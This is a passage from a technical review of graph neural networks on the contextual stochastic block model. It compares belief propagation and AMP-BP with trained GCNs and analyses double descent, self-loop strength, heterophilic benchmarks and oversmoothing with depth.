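The features of A and its direct neighbours alone give A log-odds of −0.2 + M(−1.0) + M(0.3) = −0.59, which favours class −1. Belief propagation starts at the ends of the tree. D and E each send B the message M(∞) = log 4 = 1.39. B's log-odds become −1.0 + 1.39 + 1.39 = 1.77, and its message to A is M(1.77) = 0.91. Adding C's message of 0.18 brings A's log-odds to 0.89, a probability of 71% for class +1. The labels of D and E, two steps from A, outweigh B's misleading features.

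Messages also travel from A to B, and these must leave out whatever A received from B. A's message to B therefore uses only −0.2 + 0.18 and is close to zero, which leaves B at 85% for class +1. If A passed on its full 0.89, B's own evidence would be counted twice, and B would rise to 91% without any new information. With this exclusion, belief propagation gives exact probabilities on any tree, because the branches that meet at a node are independent given the node's class. A large random graph with few links has loops, but most of them are long, so the surroundings of a typical node look like a tree.

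### AMP-BP, one round at a time

The features do not fit this picture, because all nodes share the same unknown class centre and so depend on each other. AMP-BP, the algorithm of Duranthon and Zdeborová, handles the features with approximate message passing (AMP), a simplification of belief propagation for dense data with weak individual signals. Each node has a score between −1 and 1, the probability of class +1 minus that of class −1. Labelled nodes keep a score equal to their class, +1 or −1, and the others start near zero. Each round has four steps.

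1. Estimate the class centre. For each feature, multiply every node's value by its score and add up the products over all nodes. Then divide each sum by a number that is larger the more certain the scores are.
2. Estimate the classes from the features. Multiply each node's features by the estimated centre and add them up to get its log-odds. The node's own features helped to build that centre, so subtract a correction proportional to its previous score. This plays the same role as the exclusion rule on the tree.
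3. Pass messages along the links, by belief propagation, starting from the log-odds of step 2. A further term accounts for all the missing links and stops the nodes from drifting into a single class.
4. Combine all the messages arriving at each node into a new score, and return to step 1.

In this loop, links carry label information to unlabelled nodes, whose scores then improve the estimate of the class centre. The better estimate makes the features more informative at nodes far from any label. The algorithm converges in about ten rounds, whatever the size of the graph. With 30,000 nodes, 30,000 features and five links per node, it takes about a minute on one processor core. It can also estimate p, q and μ as it runs instead of requiring them as inputs.

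Deshpande and colleagues had already stated the algorithm for the case without labels, but they mainly used it to check the threshold. Whether its accuracy is optimal is partly proved:

| Setting, two classes of equal size | Belief propagation or AMP is optimal |
|---|---|
| Features only | proved |
| Links and labels, D constant | proved |
| Links only, no labels, D constant | open when the 2023 paper appeared |
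| Links and features, D growing | provable with existing methods, according to Duranthon and Zdeborová |
| Links and features, D constant | conjectured |

The conjecture in the last row is plausible because links and features are independent given the classes, so combining two optimal algorithms should preserve optimality. Duranthon and Zdeborová also sampled directly from the posterior on graphs of 10,000 nodes. The resulting accuracy closely matched that of AMP-BP except near the threshold, where the sampling seemed to need longer to converge. They also ran AMP-BP once from random scores and once from the true classes, and both runs always ended at the same answer. They expect the two runs to end at different answers when there are several classes, or when one class is much smaller than the other. In those cases AMP-BP may not find the optimal answer, even if one exists.

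Any measured gap between AMP-BP and a neural network is real even if the conjecture is false, because AMP-BP achieves the accuracies reported for it and the true optimum cannot be lower.

### How far trained networks fall short

Zhou, Li and Zhang (2019) made the first such comparison, in *Phase transitions and optimal algorithms for semi-supervised classifications on graphs*. Their model uses a second random graph to link nodes to features, as papers are linked to keywords, instead of Gaussian features. They generated 10,000 nodes and 10,000 features in five classes, revealed 5% of the labels, and compared belief propagation with a GCN, a linear GCN, an attention network and a network based on PageRank. With four links per node, all four networks did much worse than belief propagation, even when each node had up to 20 features.

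In the most telling case, each node had ten highly informative features and ten completely random links. Belief propagation classified nearly every node correctly, while a network that ignored the links got roughly 60% right. The GCN fitted its training labels but did barely better than guessing on the test nodes, because it averages over neighbours whether or not the links are informative. Zhou and colleagues also turned belief propagation into a network whose only trained weights are the probabilities of links between classes. It matched the optimum on these graphs.

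They also tested that network on real data, including two graphs without features. On a graph of political blogs it reached 89.3% accuracy and the GCN 86.2%. On a graph of a 34-member karate club it reached 95.8% and the GCN 96.5%, a difference of less than one of the 26 test nodes. On Pubmed, which has features, it reached 70.0% and the GCN 79.0%. An algorithm that is optimal for one model can be mediocre on data that doesn't fit it. Pubmed doesn't fit the assumption of a sparse random graph between papers and features, because it has only 500 features, each shared by many papers.

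Duranthon and Zdeborová made the comparison on the CSBM itself, with five links per node throughout. They report the overlap, which is twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Trained network | n | m | μ²/α | Labels known | Overlap compared with AMP-BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPR-GNN | 5,000 | 2,000 | varies; λ² + μ²/α = 4.25 | 2.5% | up to 50% lower |
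| GPR-GNN | 5,000 | 2,000 | varies; λ² + μ²/α = 4.25 | 60% | close |
| Graph, general and attention convolutions | 30,000 | 3,000 | 0.4 | 10% | at least about 10% lower for most λ |
| ClipGNN | 10,000 | 200 | 1 | 5% | far lower |
| ClipGNN | 10,000 | 20 | 1 | 5% | lower, but closer |

Duranthon and Zdeborová compared the published results for GPR-GNN, which learns how much weight to give each distance in the graph, with the best possible accuracy. The graphs in those tests are well above the detection threshold, so labels have little effect on the best possible accuracy. Going from 2.5% to 60% of labels raises it by at most 4%. GPR-GNN catches up only because it depends more on the labels. Duranthon and Zdeborová therefore recommend testing networks where λ² + μ²/α is below 1 and nothing can be learned without labels.

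In their own experiments, they fixed the features' contribution at 0.4, varied λ, and trained networks with one to four layers and 64 hidden units. The networks came close to the optimum only when λ approached √5, where no links cross between the classes. The gap was widest at small λ. At λ = 0, where the links are pure noise, logistic regression on the features alone beat all the networks and came near the optimum. Logistic regression is also a generic method, so it is less likely that the networks fell short only because AMP-BP is tailored to the model and they are not.

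The best number of layers depended on λ, except for the attention network, which improved with each added layer at every λ. When Duranthon and Zdeborová fixed λ at 0.5 and reduced the share of labels towards zero, the accuracy of both AMP-BP and a two-layer network fell to chance, with AMP-BP more accurate until then. They trained every network for forty epochs with the same learning rate and weight penalty, so better settings might narrow the gap. Network width and graph size had little effect on the results.

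ClipGNN, a network by Baranwal, Jagannath and Fountoulakis, computes the best classifier that uses only a node's surroundings up to a fixed distance. Its accuracy improved as that distance grew but stayed well below that of AMP-BP. Its designers assumed a fixed number of features, and it came closer to AMP-BP with 20 features than with 200.

### A network that nearly closes the gap

Duranthon and Zdeborová suggested unrolling AMP-BP into the layers of a new network, as Zhou and colleagues had done with belief propagation. In 2025 Duranthon and Zdeborová got close to the optimum with a much simpler network, a linear GCN with many averaging steps and residual connections, which add a multiple of each node's current representation back in at every step. With enough depth and well-chosen settings, its accuracy is within a few percentage points of the optimum over a wide range of λ and μ. However,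 they chose the settings that maximise test accuracy, which one cannot do in practice, and their calculation assumes that D grows with n. It is therefore still unclear how much of the gap at five links per node this network would close.

The GCN remains far from optimal when λ is small and μ is large. In this regime, the features are strong enough to reveal the groups without the graph or any labels. The optimal method uses all the nodes to locate the class centre, as in the first step of AMP-BP, while the GCN fits its weights only to the labelled nodes. When 10% of the labels are known and the graph is only weakly informative, the features of the unlabelled nodes contribute almost nothing to the GCN's estimate of the direction v.

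## Exact error curves for a trained linear network

The trained networks in the last section fell short of AMP-BP, but nobody can calculate their error, so it is hard to tell why from those comparisons. The error can be calculated for a linear GCN with a single averaging step. Shi and colleagues did this for least squares, mainly to see how the error changes with the number of labels. Duranthon and Zdeborová extended the calculation to other loss functions and looked for the settings that give the highest accuracy.

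The network gives every node a score,

$$h=\left(\frac{A}{\sqrt D}+cI\right)Xw,$$

and predicts the sign of the score. Training chooses the m weights in w to minimise the squared error on the ρn labelled nodes, plus a penalty (r/n)‖w‖² on large weights. The number c sets the strength of the self-loop, and it is zero until the self-loop gets its own discussion below.

### Replacing the graph with a Gaussian matrix

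Least squares has a closed-form solution, so in principle one only has to insert it into the error and average over all graphs and features. The zeros and ones in A make that average hard. Both papers therefore replace A/√D with

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\,yy^{\top}+\Xi,$$

where y lists the classes of all nodes and Ξ contains independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/n.

The replacement is plausible because A enters only through sums over neighbours. If sⱼ is the number that the weights assign to node j's own features, a node's score is the sum of sⱼ over its neighbours, divided by √D. When there are many neighbours, this sum is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem, so only its mean and variance matter, and the Gaussian matrix reproduces both. Shi and colleagues estimate that the remaining discrepancy is of order 1/√D + D/n.

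The entries of A have a positive average, which adds √D times the average of all the sⱼ to every score. Duranthon and Zdeborová subtract the average entry from A before using it, while Shi and colleagues leave A as it is and argue that training pushes the average of the sⱼ to zero.

Deshpande and colleagues had proved that the replacement preserves the information that the graph and features contain about the classes. This doesn't imply that the replacement also preserves a trained network's error, which Shi and colleagues conjecture. Their conjecture covers every network of the form P(A)Xw, where P is a polynomial, and requires D to grow with n while D/n shrinks to zero. They support it with a calculation for one averaging step and with simulations for more steps. Simulations with two steps on 2,000 nodes agreed with the conjecture at intermediate values of D. With one step and D = √n/2,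 the discrepancy fell as 1/√n.

The error curves calculated from the Gaussian matrix also match simulations on ordinary random graphs with 5,000 nodes and D = 30. Duranthon and Zdeborová report that about 20 links per node are enough for a match in a graph of 1,000 nodes. Cora has four links per node, which makes 1/√D equal to 0.5, and that is not small.

The remaining problem can be treated as one in statistical physics, with the training loss as an energy and the trained weights as the state of lowest energy. The replica method gives the average of that lowest energy over all graphs and features. The method isn't rigorous, although Shi and colleagues outline a derivation from random matrix theory that gives the same errors for the Gaussian matrix. Averaging removes the millions of random entries in A and X, leaving Duranthon and Zdeborová with twelve equations in twelve unknowns, which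 a computer solves in about twenty rounds of substitution. Two of the unknowns, the average M of yⱼsⱼ over all nodes and the average P of sⱼ², determine the accuracy when c = 0. The network then classifies a share Φ(λM/√P) of the test nodes correctly.

### The error without regularisation

For r = 0 and αρ above 1, the equations of Shi and colleagues have a simple solution. The test error, measured as the mean squared difference between score and class, is

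$$R=\frac{\alpha\rho\,(\alpha+\mu)}{(\alpha\rho-1)\,\bigl(\alpha+\lambda^2(\mu+1)+\mu\bigr)} .$$

Since α = n/m, the product αρ is the number of labels per feature. The formula becomes easier to read as a product of two factors:

$$R=\frac{1}{1+t}\cdot\frac{\alpha\rho}{\alpha\rho-1},\qquad t=\lambda^2\,\frac{1+\mu}{\alpha+\mu}.$$

The factor 1/(1 + t) is the error of the best possible weights. The other factor accounts for the extra error from estimating m weights from ρn labels, and it is the same as in ordinary linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

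The fraction (1 + μ)/(α + μ) inside t is the share of the class vector y that a linear function of the raw features can reproduce when fitted to all n nodes at once. Even when μ = 0 and the features contain no information about the classes, this share is 1/α = m/n, because m adjustable numbers can always match part of any list of n numbers. The weights can thus use meaningless features to store node scores, which the averaging step passes along the links. This is why a GCN can learn from a graph whose nodes have random features, as it did on the doubled copy of Cora.

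The table gives the test error for α = 5 and μ = 1:

| λ | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

A network that outputs zero for every node has an error of 1, since the classes are +1 and −1. For λ = 1 the trained network has a higher error than this until it has labels for 80% of the nodes. In general it needs more than 1 + 1/t labels per feature to beat the all-zero output, and on a graph with no signal it never does.

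The training error shows how much of this is overfitting. It equals (1/(1 + t))·(αρ − 1)/(αρ). For λ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, it is 0.25, a ninth of the test error.

Squared error exaggerates the damage, because a score of 5 for a node of class +1 costs 16 but still has the right sign. Under the same assumptions the accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(t\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\rho-1}{\alpha\rho\,t+1}}\right).$$

This gives 58%, 62% and 66% in the row with λ = 1. For λ = 2 and ρ = 0.3, the network has a larger squared error than a constant prediction of zero but still classifies 71% of the nodes correctly.

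### When more labels hurt

The error goes to infinity as αρ falls to 1, where the number of labels equals the number of features. At that point, generally exactly one set of weights fits all the labels. Some combinations of features barely vary among the labelled nodes, so an exact fit needs very large weights on them. On the test nodes these weights multiply noise, and the accuracy falls to 50%.

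To the right of the peak, labels outnumber weights and the noise averages out. In the example with λ = 1, the mean score of a test node in class +1 stays at 0.25 as labels are added. Its variance drops from 1.69 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.38 near ρ = 1, which accounts for the whole improvement. To the left of the peak, infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels, and a vanishingly small penalty selects the smallest. With few labels, these weights stay small, so the error is moderate there too. The error curve has the shape known as double descent.

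The formula for R holds only to the right of the peak. There λ multiplies the whole curve by a constant, and neither moves the peak nor removes it. To the left, λ determines how the curve starts. A network without labels outputs zero and has an error of 1. Working out the effect of the first few labels by hand, one finds that they lower the error only if

$$\lambda^2>\frac{1+\alpha}{2(1+\mu)} .$$

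For α = 5 and μ = 1 this means λ above 1.22. With λ = 1, the squared error therefore rises with each label until 20% of the nodes are labelled. The curves of Shi and colleagues, calculated with a small penalty, show both cases. On a noisy graph the error rises from the start, and on an informative one it falls, rises towards the peak, then falls again. The first labels always raise accuracy above 50% if λ isn't zero, but accuracy falls back to 50% at the peak when r is close to zero.

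If there are more features than nodes, the peak moves to ρ = 1. The averaged features depend on w only through the n numbers sⱼ, so there are effectively n unknowns, and the number of labels reaches n only when every node is labelled. The error therefore keeps growing as ρ approaches one. Shi and colleagues found this numerically for α = 0.1, where the accuracy rises briefly and then falls almost all the way to ρ = 1.

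### Very strong regularisation

A larger penalty r shrinks the peak, and a large enough one removes it. Duranthon and Zdeborová found that on the CSBM the accuracy keeps rising with r at every self-loop strength they tried, so the best choice is the limit r → ∞. The scores shrink to zero in that limit, but their signs still give the predicted classes.

The limit is simpler than it sounds. As r grows, the trained weights become proportional to the sum of the labelled nodes' averaged features, each multiplied by the node's class. Training then only measures the difference between the two class averages. It no longer inverts a matrix, and the inversion is what causes the peak. For c = 0, the accuracy becomes

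$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda^2(1+\mu)\sqrt{\rho}}{\sqrt{1+\alpha+\lambda^2\rho\,(1+\mu)(1+\alpha+\mu)}}\right).$$

For λ = μ = 1 and α = 5, the two extremes compare as follows:

| Share of labels | Labels per feature | Accuracy, no regularisation | Accuracy, r → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 58% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 62% | 65% |
| close to 1 | 5 | 66% | 67% |

So on this model double descent in accuracy is avoidable, and extra labels always help a well-regularised network. The evidence that r → ∞ is best is numerical, from two signal strengths with α = 4 and ρ = 0.1, and Duranthon and Zdeborová say corner cases might behave differently. The result probably also depends partly on the model, whose feature noise is equally strong in every direction. On a second model, in which the features are pure noise and the class is the sign of a fixed linear function of them,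 infinite regularisation was only close to the best.

The choice of loss function matters little. With strong regularisation the scores are so small that only the loss near zero matters, where the squared, logistic and hinge losses are equivalent. With weak regularisation the logistic and hinge losses do better than the squared loss. They also have a peak, but it is less harmful, and for large λ the logistic loss needs no regularisation. Duranthon and Zdeborová had expected a larger difference, because in networks without a graph logistic regression can come much closer to the optimum than least squares does.

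### The remaining gap

With the loss and regularisation fixed, Duranthon and Zdeborová's formulas give the accuracies below for α = 4 and 10% of the labels, at the two signal strengths they studied. The features-only row gives the accuracy from the same training without the graph.

| | λ = 0.5, μ = 1 | λ = 1.5, μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 56% | 66% |
| One averaging step, no self-loop | 53% | 79% |
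| One averaging step, best self-loop | 60% | 86% |
| Bayes-optimal, directed graph | 65% | 99% |
| Bayes-optimal, undirected graph with the same λ | 61% | 94% |

The network's accuracy is well below the optimum for the directed graphs that the paper assumes. This is partly because the one-step network uses only one of the two observations that a directed graph gives for each pair of nodes. Its accuracy is nearly the same on an undirected graph with the same λ, where the optimum is lower. It falls short of that lower optimum by one or two points when the signals are weak and by about eight when they are strong.

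The same distinction matters for how fast the errors disappear as λ grows. The share of misclassified nodes falls like exp(−τλ²), and for the trained one-step network Duranthon and Zdeborová derive

$$\tau=\frac{1+\mu}{2(1+\alpha+\mu)} .$$

On a directed graph the optimal rate is 1, and the network's rate is at most half of that, approaching half only as μ goes to infinity or α goes to zero. On an undirected graph the optimal rate is 1/2, and the network reaches a fraction (1 + μ)/(1 + α + μ) of it. With μ = 3, this fraction is 50% for α = 4 and 80% for α = 1. The claim that a one-layer GCN learns at no more than half the optimal rate therefore holds in general only for directed graphs.

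In both cases, the network's rate depends on the features, unlike the optimal rate. The one-step network passes every label through m weights, which works poorly when m is small relative to n. Neither rate depends on ρ. In 2025 Duranthon and Zdeborová showed that two averaging steps are enough to reach the optimal rate if the two directions of the links are merged.

### How strong the self-loop should be

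The best self-loop raised accuracy by seven points in both columns of the table. Duranthon and Zdeborová found that its strength is roughly c = 1/λ. They derived this form for very small and very large λ, with constants that depend on the features, and their simulations for λ between 0.5 and 4 stayed close to it. It also held when they used 12,000 Fashion-MNIST images of pullovers and coats as nodes and generated the links with a block model.

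Without the division of A by √D, a self-loop of strength c has c√D times the weight of a link. Since λ = γ√D, by the rule a node's own features should count 1/γ times as much as one neighbour's. The earlier calculation with a known class direction gives the same ratio when the features are weak. The standard GCN gives a node's own features the same weight as a neighbour's, which by this rule is right only if every link joins nodes of the same class. At γ = 0.2, a node's own features should count at least five times as much as one neighbour's.

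For a heterophilic graph, λ is negative and so is the best self-loop strength c. Shi and colleagues reached this conclusion first. For λ = −1, the test error was much lower with a negative c than with a positive one, both in the equations and in simulations with 5,000 nodes.

When the features are informative, the self-loop c should have the same sign as λ for the same reason that favours subtracting the neighbours' mean. But Shi and colleagues found that this also holds for μ = 0, when a node's own features reveal nothing about its class. Training then uses the features only to store a number sᵢ for each labelled node, which the self-loop multiplies by c. To fit the label yᵢ, training gives sᵢ the same sign as yᵢ if c is positive and the opposite sign if c is negative. The node's neighbours receive sᵢ through the graph. If most of them are in the other class, they get a useful signal only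 if sᵢ has the opposite sign to yᵢ, which requires a negative c.

### Cora, Chameleon and Texas

Shi and colleagues looked for the same curves on real graphs by varying the share of labelled nodes in Cora, Chameleon and Texas, a graph of university web pages.

A one-layer GCN trained on Cora with squared error showed clear double descent in both test error and accuracy. With a second layer and ReLU, the error still had a peak, but the accuracy rose almost steadily with more labels. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, weakened the effect further. When Shi and colleagues replaced 30% of the links with random ones and scrambled 30% of the feature entries, the peak in the error returned, even in regularised networks. On Chameleon, replacing more of the links with random ones made the peak more pronounced, though it affected FSGNN, a stronger network, less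 than the GCNs. On Citeseer, four other architectures, including an attention network, had no clear peak in accuracy, although their error did not fall steadily either.

On Texas, by contrast, accuracy fell almost steadily as the share of labels grew. Texas has 183 nodes and 1,703 features, so α is 0.11, and the theory predicts this decline for α = 0.1, where the peak sits at ρ = 1. But Texas is a poor dataset to draw conclusions from. Platonov and colleagues point out that results on it are unstable because it is so small, and that one of its five classes contains a single node. It also has only about three links per node, far from the large D that the theory assumes.

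The theory also predicts where the error peaks, at m labels, or one per feature. For Cora that is 1,433 labels, or 53% of the nodes. The standard benchmark uses 140 labels, a tenth of a label per feature, so it is far to the left of the peak. For Chameleon, α is 0.98, so the peak should be at the edge of the range. The one-layer GCN showed double descent on Chameleon even before Shi and colleagues added noise. Word features that are rare or overlap heavily reduce the effective number of features, which could move the peak to the left.

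The training procedure made overfitting easy to see. Shi and colleagues ran 10,000 training steps with a very small weight penalty and kept the weights with the lowest training loss, whereas practitioners usually stop when the error on a validation set is lowest. The experiments show that double descent can happen on real graphs, but they are weaker evidence about whether it would occur in a normally tuned network.

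### Negative self-loops on Chameleon and Squirrel

The paper's best-known practical claim is that negative self-loops improve strong networks on heterophilic graphs. Shi and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU GCN on each of the two graphs, with 60% of the nodes labelled. Removing the standard self-loop improved accuracy on both graphs, and using a negative one, with c between −1 and −0.5, improved accuracy a little more. They then added filters with a negative self-loop to FSGNN, which had the highest published accuracy on Chameleon at the time.

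| Network | Accuracy on Chameleon | Accuracy on Squirrel |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, no self-loop | 75.8% ± 1.7 | 67.2% ± 1.5 |
| GCN, negative self-loop | 76.3% ± 1.2 | 68.6% ± 2.1 |
| FSGNN | 78.3% ± 1.3 | 74.1% ± 1.9 |
| FSGNN with negative self-loops | 79.0% ± 1.1 | 74.3% ± 1.2 |

The network with the negative self-loop scored higher in all four comparisons, by 0.5, 1.4, 0.7 and 0.2 points, but each gain is smaller than the spread across the splits into training and test nodes. The table alone is therefore not enough to establish that the self-loop had any effect. Most of the spread comes from the splits themselves, and both networks used the same ones, so comparing the networks split by split might reveal a gain that the averages hide.

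It is also unclear whether the theory predicts a gain here. Both graphs have five classes, and on average 25% of a node's neighbours share its class on Chameleon and 22% on Squirrel. If the classes are about equally large, links formed without regard to class would give 20%. These graphs are thus close to neutral, which in the two-class model corresponds to λ near zero rather than a strongly negative λ.

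The duplicated nodes in both graphs are a bigger problem. When Platonov and colleagues tested the standard network GraphSAGE, it classified 75% of the duplicates in Chameleon correctly but only 46% of the other nodes. In Squirrel, the figures were 52% and 35%. Duplicates in a group share their outgoing links, so a network that averages over those links without a self-loop gives them all the same averaged features, even if their own features differ. A self-loop adds each node's own features to the average, which can make the averages differ. This may be why removing the standard self-loop helped much more visibly than making it negative.

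After Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicates, FSGNN's accuracy dropped from 77.9% to 40.6% on Chameleon and from 68.9% to 35.9% on Squirrel. It had ranked first of 17 models on both original graphs, but ranked fourth on the cleaned Chameleon and tenth on the cleaned Squirrel. The gains from negative self-loops were measured on the original graphs, so they need to be reproduced on the cleaned ones before anyone relies on them.

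Results for related designs on the cleaned graphs are mixed. FAGCN, which can subtract a neighbour's features as well as add them, came first on both in Platonov and colleagues' tests, with 41.9% and 41.1%, but its leads of 1.0 and 1.6 points over the plain GCN were again within the spread. In *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation*, ACM-GCN, which mixes averaging with subtraction, beat the GCN by 3.3 points on Chameleon, several times the reported uncertainty, and by 1.1 points on Squirrel. Links may not help at all on the cleaned Squirrel graph. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) reports 37.3% for a GCN and 38.3% for a network that uses only the features.

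## Depth and oversmoothing when the average degree is large

The trained network of the last section averages over neighbours once. Each further step brings in nodes one link further away. A node in a graph with 20 links per node has about 400 nodes at distance two and thousands at distance three. Yet GCNs in practice rarely have more than four layers, because deeper ones tend to classify worse. The usual explanation is oversmoothing, in which repeated averaging makes the representations of all nodes alike and so removes the differences between classes that the classifier relies on. On the CSBM one can calculate when this happens, and some of the information that seems lost is still there. The results below need D to grow with n; graphs with constant D need separate treatment.

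### Noise falls first

Wu and colleagues track mixing and denoising over k averaging steps. At each step, mixing multiplies the distance between the class centres by γ, which shrinks it. Denoising divides the feature noise by about √D, because each step averages over D times as many nodes as the last. While both continue, the feature signal grows by a factor of about γ√D = λ per step.

Averaging can reduce the noise only so far, because the graph has only n nodes. After about log n/log D steps, a node's average covers most of the graph, and the noise stays near 1/√n while the class centres keep approaching each other. Wu and colleagues proved bounds of this form for graphs with more than order log n links per node. They concluded that mixing overtakes denoising after at most order log n/log log n steps, which grows very slowly with the size of the graph. For a million nodes they put this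 at about eight steps, using logarithms to base 10; natural logarithms give about five. The theorem bounds the number of steps only up to a constant factor, so neither number predicts the depth for a particular graph.

In their simulations with 2,000 nodes and ζ = 0.25, the best depth increased as links within classes became more common, and the bounds predicted it well. Keriven (2022), in *Not too little, not too much*, had already proved that some averaging helps but too much hurts on a random graph whose nodes have hidden positions instead of classes. The proof shows that a best number of steps exists but doesn't estimate it.

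### Keeping the initial features

PPNP, the PageRank network from the section on heterophily, mixes a share β of the initial features back in at every step. Wu and colleagues show that this stops the class centres from merging. However deep the network, their distance stays at

$$\frac{\beta}{1-(1-\beta)\gamma}$$

times its initial value. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.6, that is 22%.

However, each node's own noise also stays in the average, with a weight of at least β. Dividing the expression above by β shows that PPNP can multiply the feature signal by at most 1/(1 − (1 − β)γ), which is 2.2 in this example, however many links each node has. On a graph with D = 20 and weak features, two plain averaging steps multiply it by about five. In the simulations, the approximate version of PPNP was accordingly more stable than plain averaging at large depth, but its best accuracy was lower on larger graphs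 and graphs with stronger classes.

Wu and colleagues also separated the effect of averaging from the effect of training by comparing networks that train only a final classifier with networks that train a weight matrix in every layer. For the linear networks they studied, the extra matrices cannot change which classifications are possible, but accuracy fell at much smaller depths with them. Making the layers wider fixed this on the simulated graphs. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the two kinds of network were equally good when shallow, but beyond ten layers the one with trained matrices was much worse, and wider layers did not fix it. Part of what people call oversmoothing in practice is therefore a failure to train deep networks.

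### The noise that all nodes share

The noise floor of 1/√n is the average of the feature noise over the whole graph. After many steps it is the same at every node, so it shifts all outputs equally without changing their order. Robert Wang, Baranwal and Fountoulakis make a related objection in *Analysis of Corrected Graph Convolutions*, that Wu and colleagues analyse one node at a time and leave out correlations between nodes.

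We can work out how much this matters for an example with n = 10,000, D = 20, γ = 0.6 and ζ = 0.25, assuming the class direction v is known and approximating the random links by Gaussian noise as in the last section. One classifier sets its threshold at zero, the midpoint between the true class centres. Another sets it at the average output over all nodes, which removes the shared number.

| Averaging steps | Cut at zero | Cut at the average output |
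|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| 6 | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 68.1% | 99.4% |
| no limit | 50% | 99.4% |

The left-hand column rises and then falls, as Wu and colleagues describe, peaking near log n/log D ≈ 3. The right-hand column never falls, but after ten steps the class centres are only 0.01 apart, compared with 0.5 at the start, so a classifier needs a precise threshold and large weights to use the difference. Gradient descent may not find them, which could explain why the trained classifiers in Wu and colleagues' simulations lost accuracy. Floating-point arithmetic also eventually fails, as it did after nearly 50 steps in the heterophily simulations of Wang, Guo and colleagues.

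### Two eigenvectors

The limit of 99.4% comes from the eigenvectors of the graph. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Averaging k times therefore multiplies each eigenvector's share of the features by its eigenvalue to the power k, and the largest eigenvalue wins. On average over random graphs, the adjacency matrix divided by D is

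$$\frac1n\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\frac{\gamma}{n}\,yy^\top ,$$

where **1** is the vector of ones and y lists the classes. Its leading eigenvector is the constant vector, with eigenvalue 1. The class vector y comes next, with eigenvalue γ. Since 1 is larger than γ, plain averaging always ends in a constant vector.

Subtracting the first term leaves the class vector dominant if its eigenvalue exceeds those produced by the randomness of the links, which reach about 2/√D. The randomness also raises the class eigenvalue from γ to about γ + 1/(γD), which exceeds 2/√D when λ > 1. The leading eigenvector then agrees with the classes on a fraction Φ(√(λ² − 1)) of the nodes, which is 99.4% in the example.

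If a network averages over neighbours with equal weights, the leading eigenvector of its averaging matrix is constant across nodes, so a well-chosen threshold can subtract it. The GCN of Kipf and Welling instead divides each neighbour's contribution by the square roots of the two nodes' degrees. The entries of its leading eigenvector are then proportional to the square root of each node's degree, and no single threshold can remove a vector that varies between nodes. As the number of layers grows, the network's output at a node comes to depend only on that node's degree.

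### Guarantees for corrected convolutions

Wang, Baranwal and Fountoulakis use a "corrected convolution", which subtracts the leading component before averaging. They prove results for both the A/D version and the version with GCN normalisation. The feature-dependent part of their error bound shrinks with every round and the rest depends only on the graph, so accuracy levels off and does not fall again.

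Their guarantee that every node ends up on the correct side of a flat boundary covered only the version based on A/D. *A Spectral Theory of Normalized Corrected GNN Propagation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, June 2026) extended it to the normalised version. The table leaves out constants. Its last column gives the factor by which each round multiplies the remaining feature noise relative to the signal. In a homophilic graph, np lies between D and 2D.

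| Guarantee | np must be above | The same for n = 10,000 | γ must be above | Factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most nodes, A/D | log² n | 85 | 1/√(np) | 1/(γ√(np)) |
| Most nodes, normalised | log² n | 85 | √(log n/(np)) | √(log n)/(γ√(np)) |
| Every node, A/D | log³ n | 781 | k√(log n/(np)) | 1/(γ√(np)) |
| Every node, normalised | more than log⁴ n | 7,196 | k√(log n/(np)) | √(log n)/(γ√(np)) |

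When these conditions hold, very weak features are enough. In the guarantees for every node, ζ need only be of order √(log n/n) after at most order log n rounds, compared with order log n/√D in the sufficient condition for one convolution. Such weak features suffice because, after many rounds, they decide only the orientation of the class eigenvector. Summed over all n nodes, they give a signal of ζ√n against noise of 1, so ζ only has to be well above 1/√n. Dense graphs need few rounds. With γ constant and p = 1/√n, two rounds already give the best bound for every node.

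Chen and colleagues simulate graphs of 2,000 nodes, for which log⁴ n is 3,338. This is more than the number of nodes, so with a constant of 1 no graph of that size meets the density condition in the last row. The corrected network was still more stable at large depth in their simulations. They say that the condition is stronger than the log³ n they were aiming for, and that it controls an error term from the random neighbour counts. The condition probably reflects a limit of the proof more than of the method.

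Both papers also cover several equally large classes. Most nodes then contract towards their own class centre, and in Chen and colleagues' result D above order log n is dense enough for this. With C classes and a share h of links within a class, the edge signal is now h − (1 − h)/(C − 1), which also determined the gain from one averaging step on a heterophilic graph. Its absolute value must exceed a multiple of k√(log n/D), which is hard to satisfy under heterophily with many classes.

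Equal classes are a favourable case because all the directions that separate them have the same eigenvalue, so repeated averaging preserves them all. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, Wang, Baranwal and Fountoulakis found that accuracy fell with depth even for corrected convolutions, although it levelled off much higher than without the correction. They attribute the fall to the class directions of a real graph having different eigenvalues, so that repeated averaging keeps the strongest direction and loses the rest.

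### How the representations are distributed

The calculations so far treat the outputs within a class as Gaussian. Dalle and Thiran (2025), in *Optimal Performance of Graph Convolutional Networks on the Contextual Stochastic Block Model*, show that for a linear GCN the exact distribution is a mixture of Gaussians. After one averaging step, the mixture has one Gaussian for each possible split of a node's neighbours between the classes. They give explicit formulas for one layer and estimators of the accuracy for finite depth. Their experiments suggest that a single Gaussian per class is not accurate enough, and that the effect of depth may be more complicated than earlier work assumed.

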